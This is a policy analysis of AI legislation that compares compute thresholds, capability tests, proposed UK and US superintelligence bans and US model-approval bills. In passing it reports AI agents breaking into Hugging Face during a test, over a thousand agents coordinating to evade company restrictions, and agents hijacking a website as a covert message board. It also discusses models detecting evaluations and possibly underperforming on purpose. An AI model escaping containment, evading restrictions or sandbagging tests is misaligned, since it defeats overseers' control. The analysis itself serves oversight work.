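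AI has since started to speed up the research itself. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. Faster growth in training compute does not explain this, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), so better methods probably do. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated that methods are improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Their improvement must have sped up by more than overall progress did, because methods are only one of the inputs to progress.

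If efficiency used to triple every year, then at three times that pace it would triple every four months and improve 27-fold in a year. A threshold would become as outdated in one year as it used to in three. This illustration is based on one company, and a rival wouldn't necessarily have the same methods. But it suggests that a legislature would be too slow if it revised its threshold only every few years.

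Cheaper chips also cause problems. Aguirre expects faster hardware to make his limits apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually to single chips. A regulator who lowered the threshold to keep up with better methods would have to supervise many more people.

### What the count leaves out

A model often gives better answers if it computes for longer when someone uses it, but a threshold for training compute doesn't count this extra computation. Aguirre's limits on operations per second are meant to cover it. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so an agent that runs on the model in the example and writes 50 tokens a second uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a ten-thousandth of the level at which Aguirre would require a report. If 30,000 such agents work together, roughly the number on Anthropic's internal platform, they use 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and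 exceed that level. Whether the company had to report would depend on whether the regulator treated the agents as one system.

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which researchers call distillation, can produce similar abilities with less computing power. Suppose a company has a model it trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to have it write a trillion tokens of worked solutions. The company then trains a smaller model, with 10¹¹ active parameters, on 10¹³ tokens that include those solutions. This training takes another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

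The total depends on the counting rule. A recital to the EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which brings the total to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the EU's threshold. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* also counts the compute that went into the stronger model, unless a person has significantly changed its output. The total is then about 1.28 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The appendix's rule gives a better idea of what the smaller model might be able to do, but a developer that bought the data might not know how much compute went into the stronger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a simpler rule. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

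Modifying a released model can take even less compute. Training the example model on another billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 20,000 times less than the original training. This may be enough to weaken its safeguards or improve one skill. Under the European Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, which here would be 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold exempts thousands of small businesses, but it also exempts almost anyone who alters an open-weight model for a bad purpose. MIRI's limit on further training is much stricter, but it would still allow about 17 billion more tokens on a model of this size.

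Developers could manipulate even the basic count of computing operations. SB 27 would let each developer choose its own method of measurement, and Lifland and colleagues warn that a company could pick the method and chip allocation that made its research share look smallest. A common technical standard, which Aguirre also wants, would fix much of this.

### How a test becomes a legal trigger

If a law attaches a consequence to the result of a capability test, its drafters must choose the tasks, the score that triggers the consequence, and the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model gets and whether its safeguards are on.

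ControlAI's UK draft contains no compute figure and leaves these choices to ministers. Regulations under clause 13 could set test methods and thresholds for an improvement in a precursor skill, but a result above the threshold would be evidence of a material improvement, not conclusive proof. The final standard is whether an expert in AI evaluation would see a meaningful increase in the skill. A developer could therefore defend itself by pointing to a flaw in the test, but could not rely on a low score to protect it from prosecution.

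Companies already use such triggers in their own policies. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra after judging that the model could, in the right conditions, find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that in one internal test the model found two such flaws and used them in an attack. A statute could copy the policy, but it would need an independent tester because developers have an interest in the results of their own tests.

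### What the hacking tests found

The clearest recent results come from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that testers ask a model to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the AI Security Institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's 1 December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), found that both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

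GPT-6.2 Astra managed it in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that the institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

A success like this is strong evidence, because a model cannot break into a network by accident 12 times in a row. It also closely matches the UK draft, whose test is whether a system can gain unauthorised access "independently". But nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. The institute had also disabled the safeguards that public users face. Testing without safeguards is right for a law about what a model can do, since somebody may steal the model or remove its safeguards, but it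 would overstate the danger of the product on sale.

A different test could have led to a different legal result. The security company behind Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gave the model attacks on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

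GPT-6 Astra would exceed the legal limit if a law set its trigger at Zero Energy, but would be lawful if the law required an "Elite" success. Such gradings are also rough, since both models in the table did better on the hard problems than on the medium ones.

Another problem with capability tests is that once models pass every task, the test can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate" in this way, Benzinga (2026) reported. A saturated test still works for a law that bans any model above a given level, but not for the UK draft's rule against *improvements* in a skill, because it can't show whether one model with full marks is better than another.

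### Measuring automated research

Automated AI research is harder to test than hacking because the important result is how much faster a whole company makes progress. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this, which according to Cotra is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup plausibly comes from AI rather than additional computing. This is more precise than the US bill's phrase "greatly accelerate", so it gives a fair idea of how a numerical trigger would work.

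A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the question, with access to internal performance data, figures on computing and staff, and about 15 employees. It estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of roughly two, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. But Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. A prosecutor could not use those figures to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Anthropic had passed a factor of two.

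Anthropic was close to the line by its own account. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its private report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra believes Anthropic has now crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold as well.

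A law could deal with this uncertainty by requiring developers to show that they are below the threshold, which Anthropic probably could not have done. It could instead set the threshold below the level that worries legislators and accept that some companies will reach it early.

A drafter who writes "greatly accelerate" should also specify whether the law means the company's progress or its researchers' productivity. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing for experiments contribute equally to better methods. In that model, making methods improve *k* times as fast through labour alone requires *k*² times as much labour. If methods are improving two to three times as fast, AI must have multiplied the researchers' work by four to nine, and Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. The company's progress could therefore double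 while its researchers become ten times as productive.

Asking the researchers wouldn't settle the question. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

A regulator would also need to see models that the public cannot. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that including Anthropic's unreleased models raises one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He argues that the public models alone could look like a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that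 METR found most informative. The public therefore can't check the conclusion, and a court would need a procedure for hearing such evidence in private.

### Models that recognise tests, and models that already exist

Testing also relies on the model behaving as it would elsewhere. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 36 tests of capability and 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

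The finding is most damaging to a law that relies on tests of good behaviour, because a model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. In capability tests, a model might deliberately do badly. Girit and his co-authors did not show that models do this, but the possibility makes a low score weaker evidence than a high one. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has shown that it can, while one that fails may lack the skill, be holding back, or need better tools. Testers can reduce the doubt by giving a model extra training on the task and by comparing its scores with its record in everyday work. Both methods require access that only the developer can grant, unless a law compels it.

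Even a perfect test can find a forbidden ability only after the model exists, when somebody could steal it or its own agents could misuse it. Aguirre calls developing systems first and judging their safety afterwards "a dangerous road", partly because a company that has spent a fortune on a model will want to use it. Testing can itself be dangerous. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The US bill also forbids possession of a system with a listed trait, so a developer that tested honestly and found one would have proved its own offence. To encourage developers to test, the law would need to protect prompt disclosure.

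Testing at intervals during training would let the developer stop when a skill started to improve. It would not catch abilities that appear only after someone connects the model to better tools.

### Using compute as a filter and tests as the decision

Compute is a poor measure of danger, but it is known earlier than the results of capability tests, which are a better measure. Several designs therefore use compute to decide which developers to examine and other evidence to decide what happens next. The EU AI Act does this in part. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its abilities. Aguirre would use his compute caps as a backstop and set duties for systems below them according to their autonomy,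 generality and intelligence.

SB 27 shows what can go wrong when a computing threshold is the only filter. Its waiting period and its cap on research computing apply only to models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think methods already improve so fast that a new model below that line could outperform the larger, older models that the waiting period would allow. A company could then do its research with small models and escape much of the law. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Letting the regulator test any model it had reason to suspect would also narrow the gap, but only if someone told the regulator about the model.

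A fuller combination of computing thresholds and capability tests would require developers to register any training run above a fairly low threshold before starting it. Independent testers would examine the model at set points during training and again before the company used it internally, because a model that can automate research could begin to have an effect at that stage. A low threshold would delay some protein models for tests they were unlikely to fail, but a higher one might let a dangerous general-purpose model avoid testing altogether. The low threshold is therefore better, as long as the first round of tests is quick and cheap.

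The threshold would still have to fall as methods improved. If efficiency tripled every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years to cover equally able general-purpose models. ESM3, at 1.07 × 10²⁴, would then be well above it, although its abilities would not have changed. The EU and California avoid most of this problem by applying their thresholds only to general-purpose or "foundation" models, so a regulator has to judge how general a model is before applying the threshold.

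## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid?

Two national bills would make it a crime to build superintelligence: Alex Sobel's in the UK, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in the US. Both would also create offences that a developer could commit long before a superintelligence exists. Under the UK bill, guilt would depend mostly on what developers intended or which risks they ignored. Under the US bill, it would depend more on how much computing power went into the system and what the system can do.

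### The UK bill and its text

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. ControlAI wrote the text. Stan gives the bill's parliamentary title as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, while ControlAI calls its draft the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Both versions would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence.

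The clauses discussed here come from a draft that ControlAI had ready by May. Parliament often prints a Ten Minute Rule bill only shortly before its second reading, the first full debate, and may not have printed this one yet. An official text could differ in detail from the draft.

The second reading was due on Friday 13 November, but MPs probably did not debate the bill that day. Five days later, a Welsh newspaper described a forthcoming debate as the first in the Commons on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). The newspaper may have used "first" loosely, since Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, had already planned to call for binding rules in a debate on 26 October (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). Still, it would be normal for the House not to reach Sobel's bill, since Ten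 Minute Rule bills wait behind other backbench bills on Fridays. A single MP can also block an undebated bill by objecting.

### What the UK draft makes a crime

Clause 7 of ControlAI's draft contains two offences. The first is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. Few developers would admit to that aim, but clause 7(2) extends the offence to activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill, such as hacking.

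A security company might train a model to break into its clients' networks unaided, so that the company can find weaknesses before criminals do. If the company is trying to make the model materially better at this, it is facilitating superintelligence under the law, even if no one there has thought about superintelligence. It would be guilty even if the training failed, because guilt under the clause depends on what the activity was designed to do.

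Under clause 7(3), the company could not defend itself against the intentional offence by arguing that its activities were meant to produce benefits "of any kind", followed a voluntary code, or were an adjunct to other research. The rule is harsh, but without it the offence would be close to useless, since every large AI developer says it is building AI for people's benefit.

The second offence is acting with reckless disregard for the risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. Under Clause 8, recklessness requires that there was a substantial risk and that the developer failed to give it due consideration, or went ahead anyway, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

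Clause 9 makes it an offence to intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligence. It does not mention recklessness, so a business that ran one without realising what it was would probably not be guilty under that clause, although the developer might be guilty under clause 7.

Clause 14 separately bans automated AI research in which no person specifies or approves the work before each material stage. This offence carries the same maximum penalties as building a superintelligence, but a prosecutor would not have to show that the developer wanted a superintelligence or had come close to building one.

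Clause 13 deals with dangerous skills that nobody set out to create. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions, and the draft specifies three kinds:

- filtering training data to reduce material likely to improve a precursor skill
- making sure that training does not reward behaviour that contributes to such a skill
- identifying and managing other abilities that tend to improve it, as general programming improves hacking

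Ignoring the precautions without a reasonable excuse would be an offence in itself. If that failure was connected with the risk, it would also be enough to prove recklessness, unless there was evidence to the contrary.

Clause 13(6)(d) of the draft, on necessity, and clause 13(8), on proportionality, are meant to protect other AI work from overreach. A company that makes software for reading X-rays could use clause 13(8) to resist a costly filtering requirement.

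These protections limit only the regulations on precautions, not the offences in clauses 7 and 14, so the security company could not argue in court that convicting it was disproportionate under clause 13. Parliament would also have fairly weak control over the precautions. The regulations would take effect without a vote unless MPs or peers moved to annul them, although the Home Secretary would have to review the supporting assessment at least every six months.

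### The US Act: a permanent ban and a temporary pause

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced the full text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

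The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. This is stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable. Even if scientists agreed, the ban would remain until Congress amended the Act.

The Act would also forbid anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of the six precursor characteristics. The ban on possession matters most for models that already exist. A company that had trained a model capable of hacking into computers before the Act took effect could not keep the files, even if it stopped work on the model. A cloud provider that stored a copy for a customer might also violate the Act, depending on whether a court treated storage as possession.

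The ban on funding also applies to investors, who normally risk only their money when a company breaks the law. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a venture fund might be liable if it ignored clear warnings about what it was funding. The UK draft has no offence of possession and does not mention funding in clause 7, though knowingly paying for forbidden development would probably count as facilitating it.

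Deployment includes use inside a company. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, suggests why they wanted this. It says that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A ban on public release alone would not have covered those agents.

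Alongside the ban, the Act would pause work on advanced AI, which the section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan reported that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, it would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

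The department would have cabinet rank and a board of independent scientific advisers. According to the early summary by Sanders and Casar, besides writing and enforcing rules, it would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

### One training run under both bills

Suppose a laboratory with staff and data centres in both countries plans a new general-purpose model. The laboratory wants a better assistant for programmers and has no interest in hacking. The main training run uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spread evenly over a hundred days. The laboratory then trains the model further by having it attempt programming tasks.

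If the US pause is in force, the laboratory cannot carry out this run in the US. The run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the ninth day, and the first eight days would probably be prohibited too, because the laboratory would already be working on a system it intended to take past the threshold. The table therefore shows the US position after the pause ends.

| Stage | UK draft | US Act, after the pause |
|---|---|---|
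| Raising money and planning | Lawful, unless the plan is to improve a precursor skill | Lawful with a charter and a submitted plan |
| Preparing the data | Lawful with the prescribed filtering; unlawful if AI directs the work without staged human approval | Lawful |
| Main training | Lawful if the laboratory follows the precautions | Unlawful once the model displays a listed trait |
| Practice on programming tasks | Unlawful if the aim is better hacking; possibly reckless if hacking improves as a side effect | Unlawful once the model displays a listed trait |
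| Tests show that the model can hack | Carrying on regardless would be evidence of recklessness | Keeping the model is unlawful |
| Use by the laboratory's own researchers | Unlawful if the model directs AI research without staged human approval | Counts as deployment, so unlawful with a listed trait |
| Public release | Lawful without permission, unless the model is a superintelligence | Needs the department's approval; unlawful with a listed trait |

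In the UK, the laboratory is most likely to commit an offence while training the model. A model that learns to find and fix security flaws can usually also find flaws to exploit. If the engineers chose the training tasks to raise the model's scores on hacking tests, they committed the intentional offence. If they only wanted better software and the hacking ability was a side effect, a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness.

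In the US, the decisive moment is when the model first displays a listed trait, which may go unnoticed at the time. Leading models can already break into computers, so a new model of similar ability would probably acquire that listed trait before training ended. A charter does not seem to solve this, because the ban on listed traits continues after the pause ends. The laboratory would have to prevent the skill from developing or remove it under the department's supervision.

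The US pause would not affect a run on the scale of AlphaFold, which would be far below the threshold.

### Recklessness and ordinary research

Reason objects to the criminal penalties for reckless violations of the US Act. Developers often can't predict which skills a training run will produce, so a scientist doing lawful research might end up on trial because a model developed an unexpected skill.

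The worry is more serious under the UK draft, because clause 8(2) presumes a substantial risk whenever someone's activities have led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. Developers could easily trigger this presumption. Any expert would call the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests a material improvement. The draft does not specify whether a developer may rebut the presumption. A court would probably allow it, given the presumption of innocence, but the draft should state this explicitly.

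Even then, the prosecutor would have to prove the second part of the test. A laboratory that had filtered its data, tested the model at intervals and stopped when hacking scores jumped would have a good defence. Relying on containment, such as a sealed test environment or an emergency off-switch, would be a weaker defence, because clause 8(4) requires the court to disregard extra precautions designed to manage the risks from a superintelligence instead of preventing its development.

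Clause 8 is also stricter than the usual English rule. Since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, recklessness has normally required defendants to have been aware of the risk they took. The draft would also convict people who never gave the risk proper thought. Individuals, but not companies, have a separate defence. They must show that they did not intend to take part in an offence, could not reasonably have known that they might be doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. This might protect a junior engineer who cleaned data for a project that others had misdescribed, but it would rarely protect a research director.

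Supporters make a strong case that an offence requiring intent would miss the people most likely to cause a disaster. A company is unlikely to set out to build a machine that can defeat the army. If one appears, it will probably be because people trying to build something useful saw warning signs and carried on. Criminal law already punishes recklessness in other dangerous activities, such as starting fires.

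Recklessness is therefore a reasonable standard, but the presumption is too broad. Models will keep getting better at hacking as they get better at programming, so the presumption would apply to almost every new general-purpose model and do little to help a court identify which developers had behaved badly. It would be fairer to drop the presumption and give a defence to any developer that followed the prescribed precautions, unless the developer knew of a specific danger those precautions did not cover.

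US courts usually define recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which protects developers more than clause 8 does. But the sponsors have spoken publicly about what today's models can do, so an executive who kept developing one after the Act passed would struggle to claim that nobody had warned the company.

### Safety research that needs dangerous abilities

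Some research on keeping AI under control requires a model that misbehaves. A team might train a small model to deceive people, then test whether a new monitoring method detects it. Testers sometimes give a model extra training in hacking before they measure its hacking ability, so that a low score is more reliable evidence that the model lacks the skill.

Both kinds of work could be crimes under the UK draft. Clause 13 defines a material improvement by comparing a system with its own earlier performance, so a university could break the law by improving a system's hacking from very poor to mediocre, even if commercial models were far better. The team would be trying to improve a precursor skill, and clause 7(3) rules out the defence that it did so for the public good or as part of other research. The draft binds the Crown, so it would also apply to the AI Security Institute. Testing an existing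 model would remain lawful because it does not improve the model.

The legal status of the deception experiment is less certain. The draft's definition of manipulation covers a model that, without meaningful human direction, persuades people to commit seriously harmful acts. A model that only lies in a simple game would not meet that definition. Possessing the same model might be unlawful under the US Act, which lists deceiving humans as a separate trait.

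A supporter of a ban could answer that safety research has often been used to justify building more powerful models, and that if the law exempted any project that called itself safety research, every frontier developer would set one up. That is a good argument against a broad exemption, but not against a narrow one. In Britain, the Home Office already licenses scientists to work with drugs that are otherwise illegal to possess. A similar licence for safety research could limit the size of the model, require a secure laboratory and oblige the team to delete the model afterwards.

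### A pause with no fixed end

The US pause would last until a Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules, and nobody knows how long that would take. The Department of Homeland Security opened within about two months of Congress creating it in November 2002, but largely by taking over existing agencies. The AI department would have to hire specialists whom AI companies pay very well, and then write rules on questions that experts still dispute. "Fully staffed" is also an awkward condition, because large government departments nearly always have vacancies.

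The economic objection would grow stronger the longer the pause lasted. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a US think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could advance medicine and science and lower living costs.

Sanders says AI companies are like drivers heading for a cliff, who should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator. A supporter could add that with a fixed end date, companies could wait out the pause and resume development even if there were still no rules. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but a pause with no end date also gives a great deal of power to whoever runs the department. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or end it quickly with weak rules. Congress could reduce both risks by setting a deadline for the rules, specifying what they must cover, and requiring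 a vote to extend the pause if the department missed the deadline.

Even if no one ended the pause, it would also weaken as training became more efficient. Developers could still train models using just under 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of what the leading models of 2026 needed. If efficiency tripled every year, a model trained with that much compute would match today's leaders after a little over four years. If it tripled every four months, as the faster pace at Anthropic might imply, this would take about 17 months. The pause would probably slow these gains, because researchers learn a lot from large training runs. Still, if a department took two or three years to write its rules, the threshold might no longer restrict much by the time it finished.

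### What chance do the bills have?

The UK bill has very little chance of becoming law in its present form. Private members' bills rarely succeed because parliamentary time is short, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue. By that standard Sobel has done fairly well, since more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill within days of its introduction.

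The government has said that the bill is not the right approach. Ministers had set out a different approach in July, before Sobel introduced the bill. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth" bill, and that the AI Security Institute was supporting international work on safeguards. This approach leaves developers free to continue, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's later warning to Burnham about loss of control.

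Ministers could still argue that a ban in Britain alone would stop only a small part of the world's frontier development. That is a reasonable objection to relying on a national ban, but a less convincing reason not to have one, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Supporters would have a more realistic chance of getting at least some of the offences into law by amending a government bill.

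The US Act is also unlikely to pass. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) pointed out that the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Some people in the industry have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. But Roll Call reported that Trump told the United Nations in the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

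Casar's "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement is partly an answer to this problem. He raised the idea just after METR published its findings on Anthropic. He told *Machine Gods* that the restriction should last "until we have better control on the situation", so it would be conditional, unlike the Act's permanent ban. He has some reason to hope for Republican votes, since Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

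A narrower bill could leave out the department, the general pause and the ban on possession. The laboratory in the example could then train and sell a model with hacking skills, as long as it did not hand its research over to AI. If runaway AI research is the most likely route to superintelligence, such a law would cover the most important part of the problem with a much smaller burden. But it would not have covered the July intrusion at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were not designing better models.

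## What would government approval of advanced models involve?

Under an approval regime, a regulator examines a particular model, or at least a plan for one, before deciding whether to allow it, whereas a ban sets out in advance which systems nobody may build. Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed a review office inside the Commerce Department in a December 2024 bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*. By December 2026 three more detailed proposals were circulating in Washington: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act of Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

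### From notice to withdrawal

The laboratory that wants to train a better assistant for programmers first has to find out whether the law covers it. The first test can combine a compute threshold with a spending condition like the one in California's SB 27. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It put extra duties on "large" frontier developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains that these developers would have to join a public federal registry and tell the Commerce Department who owns them.

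The laboratory then tells the regulator how much compute it will use, what it wants the model to do, how it will protect the files from theft and when it will stop to test. Early notice gives the testers time to prepare. The July FRONTIER Act required less. Companies had to report a model's abilities and risks before or at deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company has usually scheduled the launch by then.

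Evaluators need much more access to the model than a customer has. They must be able to switch off its safeguards, train it further and read the logs of what it has done inside the company. They may be civil servants or staff of a private body licensed by the government.

The decision depends a good deal on what happens if the regulator does not respond. Under a true approval rule, the laboratory must wait for an answer, whereas under a veto it may proceed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a veto-style framework in which a federal evaluation is mandatory, but the evaluator cannot block the model and the developer may ship if the deadline passes. Such a check depends on the evaluator having enough staff. Understaffing delays models under an approval rule but lets them through under a veto.

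Most decisions would probably be approvals with conditions. The regulator might let a laboratory sell an assistant to security firms but not to the public, forbid it to publish the model's parameters, or limit how many agents can run without a person watching. The conditions on an open-weight model have to be right the first time, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

A laboratory that thinks the decision is wrong can appeal. US courts normally consider whether an agency acted arbitrarily, not whether they would have made the same decision, so a developer would seldom win an argument about a disputed test. Winning after a year would also be worth little if rivals had overtaken the model by then. A quick second opinion from a technical panel would help the company more than a right to sue. Under the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a state or federal attorney general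 could ask a court to block a model that a private verifier had found too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The government would then have to persuade the court, possibly after the model was already on sale.

The regulator's work continues after approval because users find ways around safeguards and connect models to new tools. Under the July bill, verifiers would have monitored risk continuously and reported at least twice a year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in an earlier proposal. Three of the bill's four reporting triggers did not require harm to have occurred. Such a deadline would matter in cases like one in May, when OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026)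 cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet.

But a reporting deadline applies only if the event fits the definition of an incident, and definitions take time to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the US still has no settled definition of the incidents the law covers.

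### Before training, before internal use or before release

A regulator who must approve a model before training can judge only the developer's plan. She can refuse it if the developer's security is poor or if the developer has not said what result would make it stop. This is the only stage before a dangerous model could exist, so refusing approval here gives the most protection against loss of control, but the decision rests on the least evidence. In practice, she would have little basis for refusing a competent developer outright, and the value of the step would be in the testing points and security measures she could require.

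Approval before internal use comes after a model can be tested but before it does real work. A company could lose control of a model it has not released, because its own agents have access to its code, its chips and perhaps the files of its other models, which is more than any customer gets. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". The other signatories included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

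Internal use has no clear starting point, because engineers try out a model long before its training ends. A regulator might workably define it as starting when the model first runs for long periods without a person watching, or first writes code that the company puts into service. Even that definition would have missed the intrusion at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models broke out during a test. To prevent a repeat, a regulator would have to set rules for the test environment itself, before or during training.

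Approval before public release is the last and cheapest of the checks, and it works best against misuse. Release is when criminals and careless customers gain access to a model, and the regulator can examine the finished product with its safeguards in place. But if the law required only this check, a company would have good reason to keep its strongest models to itself. It could run thousands of copies on its own research without approval.

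Some of the three checks can be short, which would reduce the delays that companies would object to. The check before training can be mostly paperwork. When a company wants to release a model that was already checked for internal use, evaluators could reuse those results and examine only the safeguards. If Congress will pay for only one thorough examination, it should come before internal use, because the same tests also provide most of the information a regulator needs about release.

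### The three US proposals

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three texts in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the AI policy publication Transformer. All three texts would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Trahan (Democrat) |
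| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer must have | Approval before release | Tests before internal or external deployment, and compliance with safety standards that the government sets | No binding federal safety standards to meet |
| Limits on the pace of AI research | No direct limits | The regulator may set them | No direct limits |
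| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The last row is a change from September, when a Senate draft also included a power to block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

MONITOR is the only one of the three that creates a full licensing system. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, promising oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development (press release, via Targeted News Service). MONITOR requires approval before release, so it is weaker on timing than the SAFE AI Act. Schiff seems aware of what goes on inside the companies. In September he praised the idea of placing independent monitors there and wanted a law to require it (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

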